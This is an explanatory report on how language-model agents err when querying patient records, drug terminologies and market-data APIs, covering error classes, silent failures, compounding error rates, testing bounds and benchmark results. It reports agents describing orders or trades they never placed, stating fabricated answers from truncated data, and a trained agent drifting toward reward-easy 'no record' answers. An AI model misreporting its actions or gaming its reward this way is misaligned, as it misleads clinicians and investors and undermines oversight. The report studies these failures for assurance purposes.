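# Errors by language-model agents that use medical record and financial data interfaces: what goes wrong, what it costs and what assurance must cover

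## How an agent queries medical records and market data, and where a query can fail

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it has an answer or has finished a task. Most of its actions are requests to other software. An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. A tool call is one structured request from the agent to an API, naming a function and giving its arguments. Agents now use tool calls to look up patient records, find the codes for drugs and diagnoses, and fetch market prices. Some also place orders for blood tests or shares.

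Programmers designed most of these interfaces for conventional software, where a developer reads the documentation, writes a query once, tests it and leaves it alone. An agent writes a new query for each request it receives in ordinary language, and often nobody checks the query before it runs.

In both medicine and finance, mistakes can do serious harm, the data rely on codes (a number for a laboratory test, a few letters for a share), and values go out of date, a potassium level within hours and a share price within seconds. Harm can spread further in finance. A wrong potassium value endangers one patient, whereas a trade based on a wrong price can cost the investor money and also moves the price that other traders and their programs use, so losses can reach people who never used the agent.

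### One call, from question to action

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for a patient's latest potassium level and whether she needs a supplement. Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. The agent's software puts the question into a prompt for the model, along with a description of each available function.
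2. The model decides whether it needs a function. If it does, it writes a short structured text with the function's name and a value for each argument.
3. Ordinary code turns that text into a web request and sends it to the API.
4. The API returns a response, again as structured text, and the software passes it back to the model.
5. The model reads the response together with the original question, then calls another function or writes its answer.

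The function's description is often the only information the model has about the function. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, print the description they gave their record-reading agent. It has a few lines of explanation and two required arguments, the type of record item and the patient's identifier.

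A real task takes many rounds of this. The 100 test tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) were built from real consultations between doctors and need 27 tool calls on average. The agents have 14 functions. Some only read the record, while others are write actions, which create a prescription, a referral, an appointment or a message to the patient. The agent sees only what its own queries have returned, never the whole record, so it can't take into account a fact it fails to ask for.

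### Asking for a potassium result

Many hospital systems exchange records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and API from the standards body Health Level Seven International, or HL7. FHIR stores a record as many small linked items called resources: one for the patient, one for each measurement, one for each prescription. An agent looking for the potassium level of an invented patient, number 4471, might send this:

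```
GET Observation?patient=4471&code=2823-3&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

"Observation" is the resource type for measurements. The code 2823-3 means potassium in serum or plasma in LOINC, the standard list of laboratory tests. The last two arguments put the newest result first and request only one, a combination that HL7 gives as the way to fetch the latest match. A response, much simplified, could look like this:

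```
test:             2823-3, potassium
value:            5.9 mmol/L
reference range:  3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L
status:           preliminary
sample taken:     4 December, 06:10
result issued:    4 December, 07:25
```

An agent needs more than the number to act on a result. HL7's *Resource Observation* lists what can accompany it: a unit, a reference range, comments, and a status such as preliminary, final or amended. HL7 marks the status as changing the meaning of everything else in the item. The item also has two times, one for when the value applied to the patient (usually when someone took the sample) and one for when the laboratory released it. A coded reason can replace a missing value.

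A server may split a long list of results into pages, each with a link to the next. A program that reads only the first page leaves its user "missing the full clinical picture", according to HL7's safety checklist for implementers. The checklist also covers time zones, dates in which the day and month can be swapped, and records marked as entered in error. A program with limited access may receive only part of a resource, and if it writes that part back, it can erase data it had no permission to read.

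A query that works in one hospital may fail in another because, as Knorr and colleagues point out, two sites can store the same clinical fact under different resource types, fields or codes.

### Looking up a drug

Before it can record or order a drug, an agent may need the drug's code from a clinical terminology, which is a controlled list of coded medical concepts. SNOMED CT covers clinical findings and ICD-10 covers diagnoses. For drugs, American systems use RxNorm, which the National Library of Medicine maintains and offers through an API. Suppose a clinic note reads "Lipitor 10 mg Tab". The agent could send:

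```
GET rxcui?name=Lipitor 10 mg Tab&search=0
```

The documentation for this function, the National Library of Medicine's *findRxcuiByString*, uses the same drug name. With `search=0`, which requires an exact match, the API returns an empty group. With `search=1`, which allows differences in wording, it returns the code 617314. Exact matching is the default, so an agent that omits the optional argument gets nothing back for a very common medicine. The looser search ignores salt forms, treating "morphine sulfate" as "morphine", and prescribers sometimes need that distinction.

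A looser function returns ranked guesses for misspelled or abbreviated names. In an example in the National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch*, a search for "zocor 10 mg" returns two different codes with the same top score. One is named simvastatin 10 MG [Zocor], while the other has no name because the API omits names from restricted vocabularies unless the request includes a licence key. An agent that simply takes a top-ranked candidate cannot use the score to choose between them.

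Terminology lookups involve units, result limits and dates, as laboratory results do, but in different places. The unit is part of the drug's name, and the approximate search returns at most 20 results by default. Dates matter because the list of codes changes. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm API* distinguishes active and current codes from historical ones, so a code in an old record may be missing from a search of today's list. An agent can also skip the lookup and supply a code from the model's memory, sometimes an invented one.

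### Asking for a share price

A price request looks simpler. For an invented company with the symbol XYZ, an agent might send `GET quote?symbol=XYZ` and receive:

```
last price: 41.20    market: XNYS    last trade: 15:42:07    delayed: true
```

The fields resemble those documented by QUODD, a market data vendor. QUODD's fields include the market where the last trade took place, separate timestamps for the last trade and the last quote, and a flag for prices that are 15 minutes old. QUODD lists all of these as optional, so a response can be valid without them. The currency unit also matters, because many share prices in London are in pence, and a reader who assumes pounds is wrong by a factor of 100.

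The price an agent receives depends on settings and subscriptions. Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, says its API can supply live prices, frozen prices from the most recent close, delayed prices that are 15 minutes old, and delayed-frozen prices from yesterday's close. The API reports a switch away from live data in a separate message, so a program that reads only the price will miss it. Most securities also require a paid subscription before the API sends any prices. According to older Interactive Brokers documentation, the API returns a price of -1 when no data are available, as often happens when markets are closed. An agent could use that -1 in a portfolio calculation as if it were a real price, a mistake a person would spot.

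A request for live data can also return delayed data. Market Data's *Data Freshness*, a vendor's page about its own service, states that the company's stock quotes are 15 minutes behind on every plan, even when the request specifies live mode, because the exchange imposes the delay. A field's name may also not show how old a price is. In 2024 documentation, IEX Cloud's *Real-Time, Delayed, and Intraday Stock Prices* describes a field called `latestPrice` that could hold a real-time price, a 15-minute-old price for a thinly traded share, or the last closing price outside trading hours.

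### Six kinds of error

These difficulties all fall into six classes. An error's class depends on where it first enters the cycle, whatever damage it does later.

| Error | In a patient record or terminology | In market data and trading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The agent searches prescriptions when the question concerns doses a nurse actually gave | It fetches yesterday's close when the user needs a current quote |
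| Wrong argument | It uses the code for another test, or the wrong patient number | It uses the symbol of a different company |
| Failed or incomplete response | The server times out, or the agent reads one page of three | The broker refuses the request because the user has no subscription |
| Stale data | Last week's potassium guides today's dose | The agent trades on a 15-minute-old price as if it were live |
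| Misread result | It takes a preliminary result for a final one | It takes pence for pounds |
| Wrong or missing write action | It orders the wrong dose, or describes an order it never placed | It sells when it should buy, or reports a trade it never sent |

Stale data were correct when recorded but are out of date when the agent uses them. For example, an agent uses stale data if it treats last year's potassium result as the patient's present state because that result is the newest one on record. If a newer result exists and the agent received last year's only because it did not sort by date, the error is a wrong argument.

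A missing write action was the main form of failed action in the two models that Liu and colleagues compared in detail. The agent wrote the correct order in its clinical note but never created the order in the record. A doctor who read the note would assume that the test or drug was on its way.

### Loud and silent failures

Any of these errors can be loud or silent. A loud failure returns an error that the agent or its operator can see. For example, HL7's rules require a FHIR server to reject a search that uses a modifier it does not support, and to return an error code and a clear message. The agent can then correct the query and try again. A silent failure is a call or task that looks successful but yields missing, wrong or misread data. Nothing prompts the agent to try again, so the bad data goes into the answer or the order.

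Several silent failures follow from the FHIR standard. HL7 states that an empty search result is not a failure. A server should return an error for badly formed input, but an empty set for a well-formed query about a patient or test code that does not exist on the server. Canada Health Infoway's *HTTP Status Codes* likewise specifies that a valid search with no matches returns 200, the HTTP code for success.

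So if the potassium query for patient 4471 comes back empty, there are at least five possible explanations:

- nobody has measured her potassium;
- the hospital files potassium under another code;
- the patient number is wrong;
- the result is older than the system's data;
- the agent lacks permission to see it.

Only the first answers the doctor's question. The server may add a warning to the empty set, such as that it has no record of the patient, but HL7 doesn't require one. If an agent searches for a patient's allergies, receives an empty list and writes "no known allergies", it has reported missing data as a clinical finding.

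Treating every empty result as a mistake would not work either, because "no such record" is often the correct answer. Knorr and colleagues warn that a single malformed search parameter "can silently return empty results", but for 110 of the 424 questions they used to test their agents, the right answer was that no matching record existed.

A FHIR query can also silently return too much. HL7 advises servers to ignore search arguments they do not recognise or support, partly because web software between the client and the server may add arguments. If an agent misspells a date filter, the server drops the filter and sends results from every year. The response includes a "self link" that lists the arguments the server applied, and the current version of HL7's standard requires client programs to check it. An agent can check the link only if the code around the model passes it on.

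HL7's safety checklist treats missing results as much more serious than extra ones. Both can occur when a server ignores a search argument, and implementers have wide discretion over which search features a server supports. If a server ignored `_sort` in the potassium query but applied `_count=1`, it would return one genuine potassium result for the right patient, but that result could be from any date and the newest could be missing.

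Implementers have argued for years over whether a server should ignore arguments it does not support. Chris Moesel (2020), in the online discussion *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted*, called ignoring them dangerous in healthcare. A client can request strict handling, which means the server should return an error instead, but HL7 does not require servers to comply. The current standard also lets a server that cannot run a search return a success code and put the error details inside the response, so checking the status code is not enough.

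### How often calls to business software go wrong

Researchers had begun to classify tool-call errors before anyone did so for medical records or market data. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defined seven error patterns using 150 queries about films, patents, sport and similar subjects: too few calls, repeated calls, wrong argument values, invented argument names, wrong argument types, invented function names and invalid formatting. Making too few calls was the most common error. When asked for details of a film and where to stream it in the United States, GPT-4 looked up the film and stopped. Some models also skipped optional arguments such as sorting and limits and accepted the defaults, the same habit that would return nothing for Lipitor. The models tested are now old, so the error rates are only of historical interest.

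Bandlamudi and colleagues took 88 functions from a commercial help desk system, business data service and sales platform, and generated about 750 test cases (747 in their data summary). For each case, they first sent a set of inputs directly to the API and kept the response as the correct answer. A language model then rewrote the inputs as a request in plain English. An agent had to work out the right call from that request, choosing among functions with similar descriptions.

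One taxonomy divides errors in API calls into four groups. Invocation errors are calls to the wrong function and pointless loops of calls. Input errors are missing arguments, invented argument names, wrong types and wrong values. Output errors occur when the agent cannot parse the response or the response is too long for the model. Execution errors occur when the API denies access or the server breaks down.

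On the 629 cases in which the English request reflected the inputs accurately, the errors were distributed like this. A case could contain several.

| Share of cases | Mistral Large | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 53% | 35% |
| Wrong argument type | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong argument value | 18% | 44% |
| Missing argument | 9% | 19% |
| Wrong function | 3% | 1% |
| Response the agent could not parse | 4% | 2% |
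| Access denied | 1% | 1% |
| Server error | 1% | 1% |

The agents nearly always found the right function but filled in its arguments badly. Much of this could be prevented without changing the model. In 134 help desk cases with Mistral Large, adding one example input to the function's description raised the share of error-free cases from 11% to 76% and cut wrong argument types from 50% to 10%. Up to 92% of cases ran without error when the request merely listed the arguments in stilted English, compared with 65% when it used the most natural sentences, the kind doctors and investors will mostly write.

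These rates do not carry over directly to hospitals or brokers, because both models date from 2024 and the software was neither a patient record nor a trading system. The grading was also strict. It counted as errors a number sent as text and "john doe" sent as "John Doe", although some APIs would accept either. But it was lenient about less visible errors. The output errors in the taxonomy are mostly obvious ones, where the agent could not parse the response or fit it into the model. The taxonomy has no class for a well-formed response that the agent misreads, a value that is out of date, or an action that the agent reports but never took.

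## What arithmetic says about small error rates

A real task takes many calls, so an error rate that looks small for one call can be large for the whole task. Suppose each call succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the calls before it. The chance that n calls all succeed is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. For 27 calls, the average in the consultation tasks of Liu and colleagues, the formula gives:

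| Success rate per call | Tasks with all 27 calls right | Tasks with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 75% |
| 99% | 76% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 2.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 0.27% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete at a given success rate. For a required success rate s and per-step accuracy p, that task has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per call, the chance of an error-free task falls below one half at 69 calls, and at 99.9% it does so at 693. To get 99% of 27-call tasks entirely right, an agent can make only about one error in 2,700 calls.

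Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes accuracy is the same at every step, regardless of earlier steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents depart from both of these simplifying assumptions.

### Repair and contamination

Agents can often repair errors they notice, but they notice explicit errors far more often than silent ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool fail partway through. When the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, the agents treated it as a problem in 91% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, they treated it as a problem in 59%. The 59% overstates how often they detected the error, because they also reported a problem in 27% of trials in which the call had worked. An extra instruction to check every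 result made no difference for the two models tested with it.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's calls go wrong and that it repairs every error it notices. At Kraishan's detection rates, about 98% of 27-call tasks would end without an unrepaired error if all the errors were loud, and 89% if all were silent. The repair assumption is generous, because agents do not always repair the errors they notice. Kraishan found only a weak link between noticing and repair after allowing for the type of fault and the model.

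Incomplete data is especially hard to notice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced tool faults in 2,100 runs of file, database and web tasks. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of runs. When the operating system denied them access to a file, they did so in 15% of runs, and mostly reported that they could not get the data. One agent added up only half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38% is probably too low, because in more than a quarter of the runs with this fault there was nothing to truncate.

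An uncorrected error can affect later steps. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a short list and keep a running total, then replaced some of each model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, so it may matter less for today's agents. But Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, even when the starting total was wrong. A model that adds correctly to a wrong total still ends with a wrong total. Similarly, an agent can reason soundly from last year's potassium result and recommend the wrong dose.

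*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so these figures do not show how often agents recover.

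Wang and colleagues also worked through an example with invented probabilities. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the error rate stays the same but each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% survive.

Dependence between errors can also make the formula overestimate the share of tasks that contain an error. If 1% of calls go wrong but the errors always come three to a task, only 9% of 27-call tasks contain an error, instead of 24%, though each of those tasks is more seriously affected.

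Measurements on longer tasks are mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, which would be evidence against a constant error rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, describes success as falling faster than the formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. But average success across all ten models fell only from 76% to 51%, a smaller drop than the formula would suggest.

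### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results fit a simple rule: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of calls. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks.

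Under this rule, an agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so 99% success would have required tasks that take a person less than a minute. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but the same ratios would apply if the rule held. Ord presented the rule as a rough fit to one set of mainly technical tasks and left open whether it applied elsewhere.

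Ord changed his mind about the half-life rule in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, and for every model the risk of failure per minute appeared to fall as a task went on. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life rule predicts and worse on very short ones. Ord also pointed out that two curves can fit the data about equally well yet give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. The curves therefore offer little guidance for medicine and finance, which need at least that level of reliability.

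The apparent fall in risk may not be real, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on half of the tasks and falls by a tenth with every hour on the others. The risk is constant within each task. Average success is 70% at one hour, 53% at two and 43% at three, so the failure rate appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third. It falls only because the agent fails the hard tasks sooner, which leaves a larger share of easy ones.

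Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind cannot rule out a risk that rises during a task. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks, which carry more information, and found no evidence that risk falls. For five leading models in METR's older data, it seemed to rise. This apparent rise depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and it could also appear if difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives another explanation that fits about as well, in which a task's length works like an opponent's rating in chess, so longer tasks are simply harder.

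*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. The model is good enough to show that a 99% success rate per call is too low for a 27-call task. A hospital or broker that needs an actual success rate has to measure it on complete tasks of the length its staff will use.

### Expected harm

Some errors do far more damage than others. A simple model multiplies three quantities:

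**expected harm = error rate × share of errors nobody catches × severity of an uncaught error**

The numbers in the two cases below are assumed. In the clinical case, an agent looks up patients' potassium levels for 10,000 decisions about potassium supplements. Sometimes the request fails with an error message, and sometimes the agent receives an old result without any warning. A patient whose potassium was low last month but is high today could then get a supplement that endangers her heart.

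In the financial case, an agent places 100,000 orders of £10,000 each. The broker refuses some of them. Much more rarely, the agent receives a London share price in pounds when it expects pence. It reads £4.12 as 4.12 pence and buys 100 times as many shares as it should, about £1 million worth. Selling the surplus costs about 2%, or £20,000.

| Assumed figures | Clinical, loud: request fails | Clinical, silent: old result | Financial, loud: order refused | Financial, silent: wrong unit |
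|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.005% |
| Number of errors | 300 | 20 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Share nobody catches | 1% | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors | 3 | 12 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Severity of each | 5% chance of serious injury | 5% chance of serious injury | £20 | £20,000 |
| Expected harm | 0.15 injuries | 0.6 injuries | £2,000 | £50,000 |

In the clinical case, the two errors are equally dangerous when people miss them. The silent error is 15 times rarer, but people miss it 60 times as often, so it causes four times the harm. In the financial case, severity matters most, and the silent error costs 25 times as much in total despite being 400 times rarer. A team that works through its error log from the most frequent entry down would work on failed requests and refused orders and miss the silent errors, because they would not be in the log.

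An average can hide how unevenly such losses occur. If 2.5 uncaught unit errors are expected per 100,000 orders, about one in twelve batches of that size would contain none, and its operator might conclude that the agent never makes this mistake. The calculation also treats each loss as independent, although many agents that misread the same data could trade together and move the price. The share of errors that go uncaught also depends on human reviewers, whose attention varies.

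### What a clean test can show

The rate of silent errors is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody notices them in normal use. Testers have to look for them in tasks with known answers, and a test with no failures proves less than people tend to expect.

If an agent's true failure rate is f, the compounding formula gives it a (1 − f)^n chance of completing n independent test tasks without failing. After such a clean result, the 95% upper bound on f is the failure rate at which that result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

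A perfect score on 100 tasks is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage computer networks, uses the same rule and calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to show that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed to show that the failure rate is low. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, one failure raises the number from 30,000 to about 47,000. Higher stakes also increase the number of trials needed. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a regulator starts from even odds and considers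 an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 92,097 tests without a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

All these numbers depend on the test tasks resembling real use. Suppose one real request in 1,000 involves a result split over several pages, the agent always misreads those, and the test set contains none. The agent could pass a million tests and still fail one in every 1,000 real requests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues more generally that such bounds depend on assumptions the tests do not check, and warns against presenting them as unconditional safety claims.

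Running the same tasks again does not solve this, because an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So 300 tasks run 100 times each provide much less evidence than 30,000 different tasks.

A test may also never include rare conditions, such as a market crash or an unusual combination of drugs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to bound the chance that the next task reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers can check the bound as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. The method can also correct for differences between test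 tasks and real ones if testers know what those differences are, but it cannot correct for a situation that nobody knew to include.

Graders can also miss silent failures. If a grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and it takes 60,000 apparently clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Li and colleagues allow for cheap automatic grading, but only with some reliable labels to check it against.

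Finally, a clean record is evidence only about the version that was tested. A new model may fail on tasks that the old one handled, and so may the same model after a change to its instructions, a function's description or the data service behind that function. Adding one example to each function description greatly improved the help desk results of Bandlamudi and colleagues. An edit of similar size could also make an agent worse, and the 30,000 runs completed before the edit would not show it.

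## Experiments on reading patient records

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real, de-identified hospital records, and the best agent design answered only half of them correctly. The questions came from a collection to which more than 200 healthcare professionals had contributed. Typical questions were when a patient last had a phosphate test, or whether she received any diagnosis on her first hospital visit. The answers were in a version of the research database MIMIC-IV that follows the FHIR standard.

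The average patient in this test has about 9,000 resources. The full record runs to about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), far more than the models could take in at once, so an agent has to find the relevant resources. Four-fifths of the questions need at most two resources, but the rest need about 70 on average, and a few need more than 2,000. An agent cannot tell from a question's wording how many it needs. For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer is that the record contains nothing relevant, so an agent that always replied "nothing found" would score about 24%.

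### Finding the data and reading it

Lee and colleagues compared five designs built from three tools. One tool lets the agent write its own FHIR search, like the potassium query for patient 4471. Another fetches every resource of one type for the patient, such as all her measurements. The third runs Python code that the agent writes to filter and count what it retrieved. Some designs allowed a single round of retrieval, while others let the agent search again after seeing the results. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 500. OpenAI's o4-mini scored as follows.

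| Design | Relevant resources found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One search that the agent writes itself | 43% | 25% |
| One retrieval by type | 58% | 22% |
| One retrieval by type, with code | 58% | 33% |
| Repeated retrieval by type | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated retrieval by type, with code | 68% | 50% |

Three of the five designs did about as well as an agent that always replied "nothing found". Repeated retrieval found more of the relevant data than a single round, but the share of correct answers fell slightly. The relevant items were mixed with a large number of irrelevant ones, and each model could read only 32,000 tokens at a time, about 1% of an average record. Using code raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 50%, although the agent found slightly less of the relevant data.

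The choice of model mattered less than the design. With repeated retrieval and code, the other three models scored between 44% and 47%. One of them, Llama 3.3, found 80% of the relevant resources but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Lee and colleagues also analysed the questions for which o4-mini had found everything it needed. On these, it was more accurate when it had retrieved fewer irrelevant items, but even with the fewest, its accuracy was far below 100%.

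Results also varied by type of data. The best design correctly answered every question about diagnoses and 79% about hospital visits, but only 37% about measurements and 14% about drugs. Many treatment decisions depend on measurement and drug data. When the correct answer was that no record existed, the best design was right 74% of the time, compared with 9% for the same agent without code.

Agents also have trouble writing queries. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) tested models on questions that they could answer either by reading retrieved records or by writing a query in FHIRPath, a language for selecting items from FHIR data. No approach exceeded 42% accuracy overall. Excluding runs that failed outright, reading retrieved records worked better than writing queries. *FHIRPath-QA* attributes this difference to the models' weak grasp of how FHIR organises data. Models that read retrieved records did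 better with clinicians' phrasing, while models that wrote queries did better with patients' phrasing.

*PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which tested agents on matched patient charts, points out that poor retrieval can also hide poor reading. An agent cannot misread a result it never receives, so some errors appear only once retrieval improves.

### Wrong answers that look like findings

Lee and colleagues show the steps of several failed runs. In the three below, the agent reported that something was missing from the record when it was there, and no error message indicated the mistake. Nobody used these answers to treat a patient, so the harms described here are inferences.

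The first question asked how many times a patient had ostomy output since 3 December. An ostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen that drains into a bag, and staff measure the output to judge how much fluid the patient is losing. The agent fetched 98 resources of the type "Procedure", searched them for the term, found none and answered 0. It missed the measurements because the hospital files them under "Observation". The correct answer was 68, and a clinician would have seen those entries on the fluid chart, spread over about four weeks. A doctor who relied on the zero might miss a patient who is losing a lot of fluid and needs it replaced, or might suspect a blockage and order an unnecessary scan.

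Another agent had to find the first time that day when a patient's respiratory rate was below 23 breaths a minute. It searched for 9279-1, the LOINC code for respiratory rate, got an empty result, and reported that there was no such observation that day. The hospital records respiratory rate under its own code, 220210, so the agent missed a rate of 21 at 02:00 that a clinician would have seen on the chart. A doctor could take the agent's answer to mean that the patient had been breathing fast all day, and keep her in intensive care longer than necessary. The same error would be worse if the rate had been dangerously high. The search did not filter by value, so it would still have come back empty, and a doctor who asked whether the rate had gone above 30 could have been falsely reassured.

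In the third case, the agent had to count the prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the patient's last hospital stay. It correctly retrieved her 4 visits and 77 prescriptions, then looked for the drug's name in a field of the prescription. In this hospital's data, the name is stored in a separate "Medication" resource that the prescription links to. The agent did not follow the link and answered 0, although a clinician would have seen one prescription in the medication list. A doctor might then add a second acid-reducing drug, or send the patient home without one that she needs to prevent a bleeding ulcer.

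The same code could have caused much greater harm with another drug. None of the 77 prescriptions had a name in the field the agent checked, so the code would have returned zero for any drug. If a doctor had asked about warfarin, which prevents blood clots, a false zero could have led them to prescribe a second anticoagulant, causing serious bleeding.

Some agents overcounted. One reported two hospital visits in the past year instead of one because it included an outpatient appointment. Another reported three haemoglobin tests instead of two because it searched for the word "hemoglobin" and picked up a different measurement. Searching for the hospital's own code for the test would have avoided this error. In the respiratory rate case, the agent searched for the standard code, but the hospital did not use it. Since neither names nor standard codes are reliable at every hospital, an agent has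 to look at a sample of the hospital's data first to see how staff record the item.

### Training an agent on one hospital's records

Knorr and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training software strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Their agent could fetch all resources of one type and run Python code, with at most six steps per question. They instructed it to print a sample whenever it was unsure how the data were organised.

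The training worked as follows:

1. The model made eight separate attempts at the same question.
2. A second language model compared each final answer with the correct one and awarded 1 or 0.
3. The software subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the model to make the steps in attempts with positive results more likely, and the steps in the others less likely.

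If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The most successful of three training recipes left such questions out.

Training raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 77% on 424 held-back questions from *FHIR-AgentBench*. On the same questions, o4-mini scored 47%, Gemini 3 Flash 52% and GLM-5, which has about 90 times as many parameters as the trained model, 59%. A doctor who checked the automatic marking agreed with it on 96% of answers. Knorr and colleagues compared their three recipes on these questions, so the best recipe's score may be slightly too high.

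Most of the remaining errors occurred where the agent had to follow links from prescriptions to drugs, as in the famotidine case. The trained agent did this correctly only some of the time. Asking again would seldom have helped, because over five attempts the agent got 80% of questions right at least once, barely more than its average of 77%. Nearly nine in ten of its errors were therefore on questions it got wrong every time, and a hospital that repeated each question and compared the answers would miss these errors.

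The reward also depended only on the final answer. An agent that searched the wrong resource type, found nothing and said so would earn full marks if the correct answer was "no record". This was the correct answer to about a quarter of the test questions. The model first learned to report missing records, because this was the easiest way to earn a reward. As it learned to answer other questions, it became somewhat worse at recognising when no record existed.

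Written guidance can have a similar drawback. In *PatientFlowSynth*, guidance raised the share of fully correct results, but agents gave the answer "insufficient evidence" less often when that was the reference answer. In a hospital, such an agent would find more of what is in the record but would also be more likely to give an answer that the record does not support.

Knorr and colleagues took all their records from one server with 100 patients, and they credit much of the gain to the agent learning that server's conventions. They did not test the agent at a second hospital. If an agent learns one hospital's private code for respiratory rate, that knowledge is useless at a hospital that uses a different code.

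In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and had it write short instructions for itself after failures, keeping an instruction only if it fixed more test cases than it broke. Instructions learned on *FHIR-AgentBench* raised one open model's score there from 52% to 58%. Instructions learned on other tests lowered it to between 46% and 48%, because the agent learned from them to write calls in a format that *FHIR-AgentBench* did not use. Scores varied a good deal between runs, so part of the drop may be chance.

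Reinforcement learning has also produced much smaller gains. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, trained the same small model on a mixture of lookups and orders, and its score rose only from 17% to 18%. Training on worked examples raised it to 34%. The untrained model never succeeded on 10 of the 19 types of task, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce on those tasks. The largest gain, from 8% to 29%, was in looking up a patient's average blood glucose, as the model learned that the server files the test under GLU, not CBG.

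### Scores of newer models

The lookups and orders came from MedAgentBench, an older set of 300 tasks that doctors wrote for a simulated record system with 100 patients. Five of its ten task types only retrieve information. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks for language models, reports original success rates of 4% to 70%, depending on the model. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 94% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% and GPT-5.5 89%.

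Those figures combine lookups with orders. In a corrected version of the test, Mantravadi and colleagues list each type of lookup separately, with 30 cases of each.

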